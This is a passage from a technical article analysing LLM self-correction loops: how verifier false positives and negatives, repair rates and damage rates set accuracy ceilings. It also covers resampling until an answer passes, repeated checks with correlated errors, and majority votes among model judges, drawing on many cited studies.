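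In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after reading another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2, reading Mistral's solutions, corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) and corrupted 114 of its 419 correct ones (27%). Although the correction rate was higher, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% because Llama had started with far more correct answers than wrong ones. Mistral, reading Llama's solutions, corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and corrupted 10 of its 173 correct ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

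The same accounting applies to an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which one round of self-correction took GPT-4 from 191 correct answers to 183 on 200 GSM8K problems. Reitich points out that only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so GPT-4 must have corrupted between 8 and 17 correct ones. The published totals can't narrow this range, because GPT-4 could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of its errors. Even if it had corrected all nine, accuracy would have risen only if it had corrupted fewer than nine of the 191 correct answers.

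A newer case comes from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), in which Phi-4-reasoning-plus revised its answers to all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. It corrected 27 of 99 wrong answers and corrupted 31 of 1,220 correct ones. The correction rate was more than ten times the corruption rate, 27% against 2.5%, and accuracy still didn't improve. (The loss of four answers is too small to mean much, and about half of the first attempts hit the token limit before finishing, so the model may have changed some answers for reasons unrelated to judgment.)

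Better generators may face a second disadvantage, because their remaining mistakes can be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. A model can often fix a calculation by redoing it, but it usually repeats a wrong approach when it reviews its answer. If this holds generally, *c* falls as *p* rises, and both changes make the break-even condition harder to meet.

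Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, use the same four rates to decide whether to revise an individual draft. If the draft has probability *b* of being correct, given every verdict so far, revising it has an expected gain of (1 − *b*)*c* and an expected loss of *bd*, so it is worth revising only if *b* is below *c*/(*c* + *d*). For the small model Qwen2.5-3B under normal conditions, they measured *c* = 0.42 and *d* = 0.02, giving a threshold of 0.95. When they altered details in the refiner's copy of the problem, *c* fell to 0.32 and *d* rose to 0.79, lowering the threshold to 0.29. A draft with a 60% chance of being correct is therefore worth revising under normal conditions but not with the altered problem. The verifier's error rates don't change the threshold, but they determine how reliably the verdicts indicate which side of it a draft is on.

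### Stopping at the first acceptance

The usual loop ends as soon as the verifier accepts a draft. Here we derive its maximum accuracy from the definitions, assuming a verifier with no false negatives because that case is easiest.

With *m* = 0, every correct draft is safe. Let *k* be the chance that a draft which is currently wrong eventually leads to a correct final answer. The verifier must first reject it, with probability 1 − *f*. The refiner then either repairs it, with probability *c*, or produces another wrong draft. If each verdict is independent of the earlier ones, the new wrong draft has the same chance *k* as the old one. So

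*k* = (1 − *f*)[*c* + (1 − *c*)*k*], which gives *k* = (1 − *f*)*c* / [*f* + (1 − *f*)*c*].

The ceiling for the whole batch is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*c* / [*f* + (1 − *f*)*c*].

In each round, a wrong draft has a chance *f* of being accepted as the final answer and a chance (1 − *f*)*c* of being corrected. The chance that it is corrected before it is accepted is *k*.

Suppose that 40% of first drafts are correct and the refiner repairs 15% of the wrong drafts it receives. If the loop returns its latest version when it reaches its limit, accuracy develops like this:

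| False positive rate | 1 revision | Up to 5 | Up to 20 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 47.7% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.1 | 48.1% | 65.4% | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.01 | 48.9% | 72.5% | 94.4% | 96.2% |

The best and worst verifiers differ by less than five points in accuracy after one revision, but by 48 points at the ceiling. An experiment with a single revision, such as SCORE, can therefore greatly understate how much false positives reduce accuracy in a longer loop. With the *f* = 0.5 verifier, accuracy barely rises after the fifth revision, because by then the verifier has accepted nearly every draft, right or wrong.

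When *f* is small, the error left at the ceiling is roughly (1 − *p*)*f*/*c*, so halving the false positive rate reduces it about as much as doubling the repair rate. A verifier that is adequate for a strong refiner may be too lenient for a weak one. With *f* = 0.1, a refiner with a 60% repair rate fixes 84% of wrong drafts before the verifier accepts them, while one with a 15% repair rate fixes 57%.

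If *f* is zero and *c* is not, the ceiling is 100%. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) models this case, a loop with a formal checker, as an absorbing Markov chain. Such a chain moves at random between states until it reaches one it can't leave, which here is a verified result. The paper estimates that the loop needs about 4/δ steps, where δ is the chance of making progress at each step. The guarantee of reaching a verified result depends on δ staying above zero. No checker can ensure this, because a refiner that can't solve the problem will keep failing even if the verifier is sound.

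To include false negatives, let *A* be the chance that a currently correct draft leads to a correct final answer, and *B* the same chance for a currently wrong one. Then

*A* = (1 − *m*) + *m*[(1 − *d*)*A* + *dB*]

*B* = (1 − *f*)[*cA* + (1 − *c*)*B*].

In the equation for *A*, the verifier either accepts the correct draft or sends it to the refiner, which may keep it correct or break it. The equation for *B* is the earlier one, except that a repaired draft may now meet a wrongful rejection. Solving the two gives *B* = *kA*, with the same *k* as before, and

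*A* = (1 − *m*) / [(1 − *m*) + *md*(1 − *k*)].

The ceiling is *A* times the one without false negatives.

False negatives often lower the ceiling only slightly. Suppose the verifier with *f* = 0.1 also rejects 20% of correct drafts, and the refiner breaks half of the correct drafts it receives. The ceiling falls from 74.5% to 70.7%. From there, halving the false negative rate raises the ceiling by about two points, while halving the false positive rate raises it by about eleven. When *f* = 0, *k* and *A* both equal 1 for any *m*, provided the verifier accepts some correct drafts and the refiner makes some repairs. The loop may break a correct answer several times, but it continues until the verifier accepts a correct one. A sound verifier's false negatives therefore add rounds without lowering accuracy, at least when there is no limit on rounds.

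Very high false negative rates can cause most correct first answers to be lost. With the error rates that Stechly and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on graph colouring, and the same illustrative refiner, *A* would be about 0.22, so a correct first answer would survive only about a fifth of the time.

### Judging every draft again

Some loops run for a set number of rounds and never treat an acceptance as final. The verifier judges the current draft again each round, and the refiner rewrites it only after a rejection. If each verdict is fresh, the one-round formula applies every time, with the latest accuracy in place of *p*. Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, at

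(1 − *f*)*c* / [*md* + (1 − *f*)*c*].

The final accuracy no longer depends on the base rate, so a loop that starts with mostly correct drafts ends up as accurate as one that starts with none. False positives also lose most of their effect, because a wrong draft that the verifier accepts now has to pass again in the next round. But correct drafts are also rechecked every round, and each time the verifier wrongly rejects one, the refiner may break it.

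The next table compares the two ceilings, keeping *p* = 0.4, *c* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.5:

| *f* | *m* | Stop at first acceptance | Judge again every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 47% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 74% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 96% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 43% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 71% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 95% | 60% |

Continuing to judge after an acceptance works much better than stopping there if the verifier is lenient and rarely rejects a correct answer, but it is a mistake if the verifier is strict and accepts almost no wrong answers. The priority is usually to reduce false positives in a loop that stops at the first acceptance, and to reduce false negatives or find a refiner that does less damage in a loop that keeps judging.

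A loop that revises every draft behaves as though the verifier rejected everything, and its accuracy ceiling is *c*/(*c* + *d*). *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) forced a coding model to keep revising its programs. The share of correct programs fell from 82.0% after the first revision to 67.3% after the second. By the third, 16.0% of the runs had produced a correct program and then revised it into an incorrect one.

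Judging a draft again helps only if the verdict can change. A test suite or proof checker normally gives the same verdict every time, and so does a language model that always picks its most likely output. As Wu and colleagues note, rerunning a deterministic verifier yields no new information. If the verifier accepts a wrong draft, it will accept the same text in every later round, so the draft never reaches the refiner. Judging again then gives the same result as stopping at the first acceptance, and the 88% in the table falls to 47%.

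A fixed verifier also repeats a wrong rejection if the refiner returns the correct draft unchanged, as Gemini usually did in Tanveer's experiment. This continues until the refiner changes the draft or the loop runs out of rounds.

Real language models' verdicts fall between fresh and fixed, because some wrong drafts are more convincing than others. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) therefore gives each draft its own chance of acceptance. Two verifiers with the same average *f* of 0.5 can then behave very differently when checks are repeated. If a verifier accepts each wrong draft with probability 0.5 on every check, it will soon reject any of them. But if it always accepts the same half of the wrong drafts and rejects the rest, repeating the check changes nothing. A later section covers how much repeated checks and fresh attempts can help. For fresh attempts, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably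 Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that the error rate among accepted answers doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

### The theory of repeated self-correction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same kind of ceiling for a model that has no separate verifier. They ask the model the question again, with its previous answer in view, and it answers again, so judging and refining happen in one step. Two quantities describe that step. The confidence level *CL* is the chance that a correct answer stays correct, and the critique score *CS* is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. If both stay constant, accuracy after *t* rounds is

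*Acc_t* = *Upp* − α^*t*(*Upp* − *Acc*_0),

where *Upp* = *CS*/(1 − *CL* + *CS*) and α = *CL* − *CS*. *Acc*_0 is the initial accuracy, *Upp* is the ceiling, and α is the fraction of the distance to the ceiling that remains after each round. Substituting 1 − *md* for *CL* and (1 − *f*)*c* for *CS* turns *Upp* into the ceiling for a loop that judges every draft again.

With *CL* = 0.95 and *CS* = 0.2, for example, *Upp* is 0.8 and α is 0.75. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65% after one round and about 75% after five. A model that starts at 90% with the same two rates falls to 87.5% after one round and then keeps falling towards 80%. Yang and colleagues call *Upp* the "upper bound", which is misleading when the model starts above it.

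They tested the theory on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen-Max and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general questions, but ran only some of the 64 combinations. For each one they ran, they measured the two rates in a single round, used them to predict accuracy in the next several rounds, and compared the predictions with measured accuracy over five rounds. The plotted curves agreed closely. They also artificially set Llama3-8B's initial accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, and it converged to about the same final accuracy each time. This is good evidence for the less intuitive part of the theory, that the effect of initial accuracy fades over successive rounds.

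When the prompt asked "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B abandoned more of its correct GSM8K answers, *Upp* fell below the initial accuracy, and accuracy declined towards it. With an oracle that protects correct answers, *CL* is 1 and the predicted ceiling is 100%. The formula implies only that a ceiling exists, and its height depends on two rates that training can change. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning self-correction without external feedback, is therefore too strong. All of the tests used self-correction without external feedback, so they don't show whether the curve fits a loop with a separate verifier, let alone one that stops at the first acceptance.

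*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) models repeated self-correction as a Markov process with two states, correct and incorrect. Its error correction rate and error introduction rate are the same as Reitich's correction and corruption rates, and Reitich cites the paper as an independent derivation of the same break-even condition. Liu and Meng use this condition to decide when to iterate, continuing only while the ratio of the error correction rate to the error introduction rate exceeds *Acc*/(1 − *Acc*).

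In tests of seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of everyday reasoning, only the models that introduced errors into fewer than 0.5% of correct answers avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. The 0.5% boundary describes these models on these datasets and doesn't follow from the theory, in which the tolerable rate depends on the model's accuracy and how often it corrects its errors. At 60% accuracy, a model that corrects 15% of its errors can corrupt up to 10% of its correct answers without losing accuracy.

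Liu and Meng also changed the introduction rate directly by telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it. This lowered the rate from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can lower accuracy by at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. Preventing new errors stopped the decline, but the gain was tiny because the model still corrected almost none of its existing errors.

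### Where constant rates fail

Every ceiling above depends on the rates measured in the first round staying constant in later rounds. The repair rate is the least likely to stay constant, because the refiner fixes the easy errors first. Suppose that 80 drafts are wrong, and that the refiner has a 50% chance of repairing each of 40 drafts in any round but can never repair the other 40. On average, it fixes 20 of 80 in the first round, 10 of the remaining 60 in the second, and 5 of 50 in the third. The measured repair rate falls from 25% to 17% to 10%, although the refiner hasn't changed. With a perfect verifier, the constant-rate formula predicts that the loop will eventually repair all 80 drafts, but the refiner can repair only 40.

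Wu and colleagues measured a steeper decline. When Qwen2.5-3B revised every draft under normal conditions, its repair rate fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth. With their first-round rates, the constant-rate formula predicts that accuracy would rise from 74% to about 94% after five rounds, but it rose only to 87.5%.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), all seven models gained the most from their first attempt to repair their code. That alone doesn't prove that the repair rate fell, because a constant rate would also produce shrinking gains as each round leaves fewer programs to fix. Three of the models gained nothing in the fourth round, which is better evidence of a falling rate.

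How well correction and corruption rates predict accuracy also depends on the mix of problems, even for a single round. Reitich measured both rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of depth and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new set had the same mix of depths, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy with an average error of about 0.8 points. When the new set contained only one depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each depth cut it to 3.8. Rates from a benchmark may therefore predict accuracy poorly for a product whose users ask harder questions.

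Small changes in what the refiner sees can have large effects. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. When Reitich also showed it helper material written by Mistral, it broke 100.

Assuming a constant false positive rate can be too pessimistic. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a verifier whose chance of accepting a wrong answer varies from problem to problem. In an extreme case with an average *f* of 0.1, the verifier accepts every wrong draft on a tenth of the problems and none on the rest. With *p* = 0.4 and no false negatives, a loop that stops at the first acceptance loses a tenth of the initially wrong answers in the first round and can repair all the others. Its accuracy ceiling is 94%, compared with 74.5% when every wrong draft faces the same 10% risk in every round. The verifier wrongly accepts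 the same share of first drafts in both cases, but in the extreme case it makes no new false acceptances in later rounds.

The verifier can also get worse as the loop continues. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models judging their own answers failed to recognise correct ones and, over several iterations, changed them to incorrect ones. A ceiling calculated from first-round rates is therefore only an estimate. It will be too high if the remaining errors are harder to repair or the verifier gets worse, and too low if the verifier's false positives are concentrated on a few problems.

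## Can more attempts or more checks make up for false positives?

Instead of revising a rejected draft, a loop can resample until the verifier accepts an answer. Stechly and colleagues found that this worked about as well as refinement in three of their four tasks, but their verifiers never accepted a wrong answer. If a verifier sometimes does, extra attempts make the loop more likely to return an answer without making that answer more likely to be correct. Extra checks can improve those odds, since a wrong answer that passes one check may fail the next. They help less when the checks often make the same mistakes.

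### Sampling until an answer passes

On any one problem, each fresh attempt ends in one of three ways. The verifier accepts a correct answer, with probability *a* = *p*(1 − *m*), accepts a wrong one, with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, or rejects the answer, and the loop tries again. It therefore accepts an answer with probability *s* = *a* + (1 − *p*)*f*. These probabilities are the same on every attempt, because the generator gets the same prompt each time, without its earlier answers. So whichever attempt ends the loop, the accepted answer is correct with probability *a*/*s*, which is the verifier's precision.

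Suppose the generator is right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. After one attempt, the loop has accepted a correct answer 40% of the time, a wrong one 6% of the time, and no answer the remaining 54%. After five attempts, it has accepted a correct answer 83% of the time and a wrong one 12% of the time. With more attempts, these figures approach limits of 87% and 13%.

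The refinement ceiling equals the resampling ceiling when the repair rate *c* equals *p* and the damage rate equals 1 − *p*, because a fresh attempt is correct with probability *p* regardless of earlier attempts. So in the long run, starting over beats refining if the generator solves the problem from scratch more often than the refiner repairs a wrong draft. A refiner with a 15% repair rate would reach only 74.5% in the example above. If the generator solved the problem 5% of the time, the same refiner would reach 60%, while resampling would reach 34%.

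*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loop needs 1/*s* attempts on average, or about seven for the problem with *p* = 0.05. Reducing *f* from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise precision from 34% to 84%, but the loop would then need about 17 attempts because it would stop less often on wrong answers. Rearranging the paper's result for accuracy gives the gain over a single unchecked answer as *p*(1 − *p*)*J*/*s*, where *J* (Youden's index) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Resampling is therefore worthwhile with any verifier that accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, at least if the number of attempts doesn't matter and a wrong answer is no worse than none.

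### Weak generators and incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran the original experiment on this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. As the verifier, they used the tests that come with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. To judge whether programs were actually correct, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to the same tasks. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false positive. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

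One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded them down to whole numbers, and it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or took too long on large inputs.

Across several model families, the weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. If a strong model's single answers are correct more often than a weak model's passing answers, the weak model can't catch up however many times it tries. Stroebl and colleagues found this to be true of several models they compared with GPT-4o, so even thousands of samples from these cheaper models wouldn't match its accuracy without better tests.

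(Stroebl and colleagues call the wrong share of passing programs a "false positive rate", but it is one minus precision, not *f*. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, computed *f* from the same HumanEval programs and found that it rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, although the two quantities move in opposite directions. Both results can be true because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs. If 10% of the weak model's programs were correct and 90% of the strong one's, these values of *f* would make about 12% of the weak model's passing programs wrong and about 3% of the strong one's.)

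Much of the gap came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and the relationship between ability and precision was stronger when only these tasks were analyzed. False positives were also worse code in ways the tests didn't measure, as they followed instructions on naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did.

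The models are now old and the exercises easy, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current systems. The setup also favored the verifier, because people had written the tests and Stroebl and colleagues removed the tasks on which the original tests rejected programs that passed the extended ones. A system that writes its own tests would probably accept some incorrect programs and reject some correct ones.

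### Why later acceptances deserve less trust

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are best when a wrong answer does harm. A correct program scored 1 point, a false positive lost some multiple of that, and returning nothing scored 0. They tried up to 200 attempts per task and averaged over 1,000 random orderings of the programs. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. With a large enough penalty for false positives, it was best to make no attempts.

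If every problem were equally hard, a finite limit such as five attempts would make no sense. Suppose a false positive does *r* times as much harm as a correct answer does good. An attempt is then worth making only if more than *r*/(1 + *r*) of the answers accepted at that attempt are correct, or 80% when *r* is 4. On a single problem, this share is the same at every attempt, so the loop should either continue until an answer passes or not start.

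The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because some tasks were easy and others hard. The model solved easy tasks within an attempt or two and then stopped working on them, so most of the tasks that reached a tenth attempt were hard. On hard tasks, most of the programs that passed were wrong. Although the generator has no memory of earlier attempts, more rejections make it more likely that the task is hard.

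An appendix to the same paper has a simple model of this, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator solves them 87% of the time. It solves the other 42% only 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through the attempts with these values gives:

| Attempt | Easy tasks among those still open | Wrong share of programs accepted at this attempt |
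|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 2 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | 3% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 62% |

The false positive rate *f* is 25% in every row, and only the mix of tasks changes. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, the loop should stop after two attempts, because most of the programs accepted on the third are wrong. If it does four times as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does ten times as much, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

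The mix of tasks also lowers the ceiling. Unlimited resampling would reach only 72%, although precision on first attempts is 84%, because the ceiling is the average of the precision on each task, and precision on the hard tasks is 37%. Easy tasks supply most of the acceptances on the first attempt, so precision measured then is higher than it will be on later attempts and overestimates the ceiling.

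Stopping early makes sense only if the system can return nothing and doing so is better than returning a wrong answer. On a benchmark that scores both as zero, more attempts never lower the expected score. Stroebl and colleagues also found large differences between models that they couldn't explain. With more attempts, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. For those models, the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty for a false positive was low.

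### How far selection falls behind generation

Iyengar's paper, from October 2026, turns this reasoning into a method called SPLIT for deciding how to spend a budget on attempts and checks. Suppose that a system draws *N* answers to one problem and submits a random one of those that the verifier accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. The chance of submitting a correct answer is

*S_N* = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

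As before, *a* is the chance that one answer is both correct and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted. The second factor is the probability that at least one of the *N* answers passes. It approaches 1 as *N* grows, so *S_N* approaches the precision *a*/*s*. Averaging *S_N* over problems of different difficulty gives the accuracy on a whole benchmark.

False positives matter less when *N* is small. Iyengar shows that the loss from them is at most *N* times the average *f*, compared with a verifier that accepts the same correct answers and no wrong ones. With *f* = 0.01, the loss over five attempts is at most five percentage points. An unsound verifier can therefore look almost as good as a sound one in an experiment with few attempts.

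The gap between producing a correct answer and choosing it can be large. Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced at least one correct answer to 98% of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. This share is called coverage. Majority voting, which chooses the most common answer, was right on about 43%. It has no verifier that accepts or rejects answers, but it has the same weakness, because drawing more samples doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

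Coverage grows more slowly than average accuracy suggests. The model solved a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, so if all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. The measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped only a little, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B struggled with largely the same problems. Mixing them raised coverage by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent. Software agents also share failures. In SWE-Bench Verified, a test of agents on real code, 26 of the 500 GitHub issues had not been solved by any of the 175 submitted systems.

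To plan a budget, SPLIT needs a small labelled pilot, usually 32 answers to each of a set of practice problems. From these it estimates how difficulty varies, how often the verifier errs, and how far the models and repeated verdicts share their errors. It then predicts the accuracy of each way to divide the budget and picks the best. Iyengar calibrated it on half of each benchmark and measured how far its choices fell short of the best possible choice on the other half:

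| Benchmark and verifier | SPLIT, points short of best | A fixed rule, points short of best |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 12.35 (always use the strongest model) |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | 0.94 (always use the strongest model) |
| MATH-500, language-model judges | 0.06 | 1.69 (nine verdicts on each answer) |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | 2.58 (one verdict on each answer) |
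| SWE-Bench Verified, model that scores patches | 0.33 | 2.62 (fixed threshold for acceptance) |

(CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.)

The largest difference is less impressive than it looks. On MATH, always using the strongest model lost 12 points because it submitted nothing at small budgets, which didn't cover even one sample. SPLIT also has several versions, and none was best everywhere. On SWE-Bench Verified, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every issue fell 2.36 points short, hardly better than the fixed threshold. Choosing between versions automatically fell 0.56 short. Still, the fixed rules failed in different settings, which is good evidence against following any of them without measuring first.

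The SWE-Bench results also show that how strict a verifier should be depends on the number of attempts. With a single attempt, filtering patches through the verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and the agent had nothing else to submit. SPLIT therefore used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. With more attempts, rejecting a correct patch does less harm because the agent has others to submit, so a system can use a stricter threshold to reduce false positives. More attempts can therefore indirectly make up for some of the verifier's leniency, but only if the verifier has an adjustable threshold, which a fixed test suite does not.

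### Checks that must all pass

The other way to use extra compute is to check each answer more than once. If an answer must pass *k* checks and the checks err independently, the false positive rate falls from *f* to *f*^*k*. A verifier that accepts a tenth of wrong answers would accept one in a thousand after three checks. The share of correct answers that survive also falls, from 1 − *m* to (1 − *m*)^*k*, but much more slowly if *m* is small.

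Take the hard case from earlier, with 5% of answers correct and both error rates at 10%. One check gives a precision of 32%, and three independent checks would give 97%. Now suppose instead that one wrong answer in twenty fools every check, while the others pass each check about 5% of the time. The average false positive rate is still 10%, so a single check looks exactly the same. The difference appears only when the system adds more:

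| Checks, all of which must pass | Correct answers that survive | Precision if errors are independent | Precision with a 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 81% | 45% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| 5 | 59% | over 99.9% | 38% |
| 10 | 35% | over 99.9% | 27% |

With the blind spot, two checks remove nearly all the wrong answers that any check can remove. Each later check mainly rejects correct answers, so precision falls and is lower after ten checks than after one. This example assumes that every correct answer faces the same 10% risk of rejection at every check. If the verifier always rejected the same tenth of correct answers, precision would level off instead of falling.

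*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* develops the general theory, in which each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, and the share of wrong answers that pass all *k* checks is the average of α^*k*. The first check passes a share of wrong answers equal to the average of α. The second passes a larger share of the wrong answers that reach it, because those that survived the first check tend to have a higher α. In the blind-spot example, undetectable answers make up half of the wrong answers that survive the first check and 95% of those that survive the second.

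The paper works out a case in which half of the answers are correct, each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Five checks give a reliability of 95.3%, compared with 99.8% if the checks were independent. Ten give 98.2% instead of 99.9994%, a failure rate about 3,000 times higher. More checks still make failures rarer, but the failure rate falls as a power of the number of checks, *k*, rather than exponentially. In this case, once *k* is large, doubling it cuts the remaining failures to about a third.

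If the verifier can never catch some wrong answers, precision again has a ceiling. With half of the answers correct and 10% of the wrong ones undetectable, no number of checks can raise precision above 91%. If correct answers also differ in how easily they pass, more checks can eventually lower precision. In another of the paper's examples, each check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Precision peaks at 79% with five checks and falls to 62% with twenty, because few correct answers are almost certain to pass each check.

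In a loop that keeps generating answers, a verifier that isn't sound lowers precision when it rejects correct ones, because each rejection gives the loop another chance to accept a wrong answer. This is why *a*/*s* falls when *a* does. The paper suggests that such rejections take time but don't lower precision, which is true only if the verifier is sound.

All of its experiments use synthetic data, so they show that the estimation method works, not how strongly real verifiers' errors correlate. Two verdicts on each of a set of wrong answers are enough to estimate the correlation, provided the answers come from the generator that the system will use. Estimating the ceiling is much harder. With five verdicts per answer, wrong answers that always pass could barely be distinguished in simulations from ones that pass 97% of the time, although only the first kind caps precision. Separating them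 took 50 verdicts per answer. The paper's advice is to measure the correlation and, if it is high, to stop adding similar checks and find one that errs differently, such as a model from another family or a program. A later section discusses why models from one family share errors.

### Votes among judges

Requiring every check to pass rejects many correct answers, so many systems take a majority vote of several verdicts instead. Voting amplifies whichever verdict the judges tend to give. If each judge accepts a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a large panel will almost always reject it, but if each accepts it 75% of the time, the panel will accept it even more often than a single judge would, almost always.

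Iyengar gives the exact condition under which this lowers the ceiling for resampling. Let *T_k* be the share of correct answers that a majority of *k* verdicts accepts and *F_k* the share of wrong ones. Then *k* verdicts give a lower ceiling than one verdict if and only if

*F_k*/*F*_1 > *T_k*/*T*_1.

Voting lowers precision if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Suppose 40% of answers are correct, and 60% of the wrong ones pass each verdict with probability 0.75 while the rest pass with probability 0.05. A very large panel then raises *F* from 0.47 to 0.60. If the judges always agree about each correct answer and accept 90% of them, voting doesn't change *T*, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. If each correct answer instead passes each verdict with probability 0.6, the panel accepts all of them, and precision rises from 46%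 to 53% despite the extra false positives.

Real judges met the condition on one benchmark but not on another. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, treating each call as a verdict from a judge picked at random. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, which is a smaller proportional increase. Voting lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely moved and final accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points, so the extra verdicts did little harm but weren't worth their cost.

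On GPQA, the same judges' mistakes were less consistent. With nine verdicts, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 with 64. The gain was larger with 64 because more attempts bring accuracy closer to the precision ceiling, which the extra verdicts had raised. More attempts and more checks can therefore work together if the checks remove different errors.

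Using judges from many companies doesn't ensure that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes,

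*n*_eff = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The formula gives nine judges the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6, votes. Five judges provided 90% of the independence that nine did.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, about 4.5 points better than its average judge but about the same as its best judge (71.8%). On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their votes were independent. Kohli also tried methods that weight judges by accuracy or model their individual error patterns. Even with the correct labels to learn from, these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the votes were not independent.

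These results may overstate the problem for mathematics or code. Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human labellers, so for many items the "correct" label was only the majority's preference. When models share a reading of an ambiguous sentence that differs from the majority's, they are counted as sharing an error. But a similar analysis of a test in which models judge which of two responses is better gave an effective panel size of 2.0, so ambiguous sentences probably aren't the whole explanation.

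### When combining verifiers works

The best case for combining weak verifiers is a system called Weaver. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question and scored them with 33 open models, none of which was a reliable judge on its own. Some were ordinary language models asked for a verdict, and others were reward models, which developers train to score answers. Weaver submits the answer with the highest combined score. These are its average results on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions:

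| How the system chooses an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote among the 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Oracle verifier | 91.9% |

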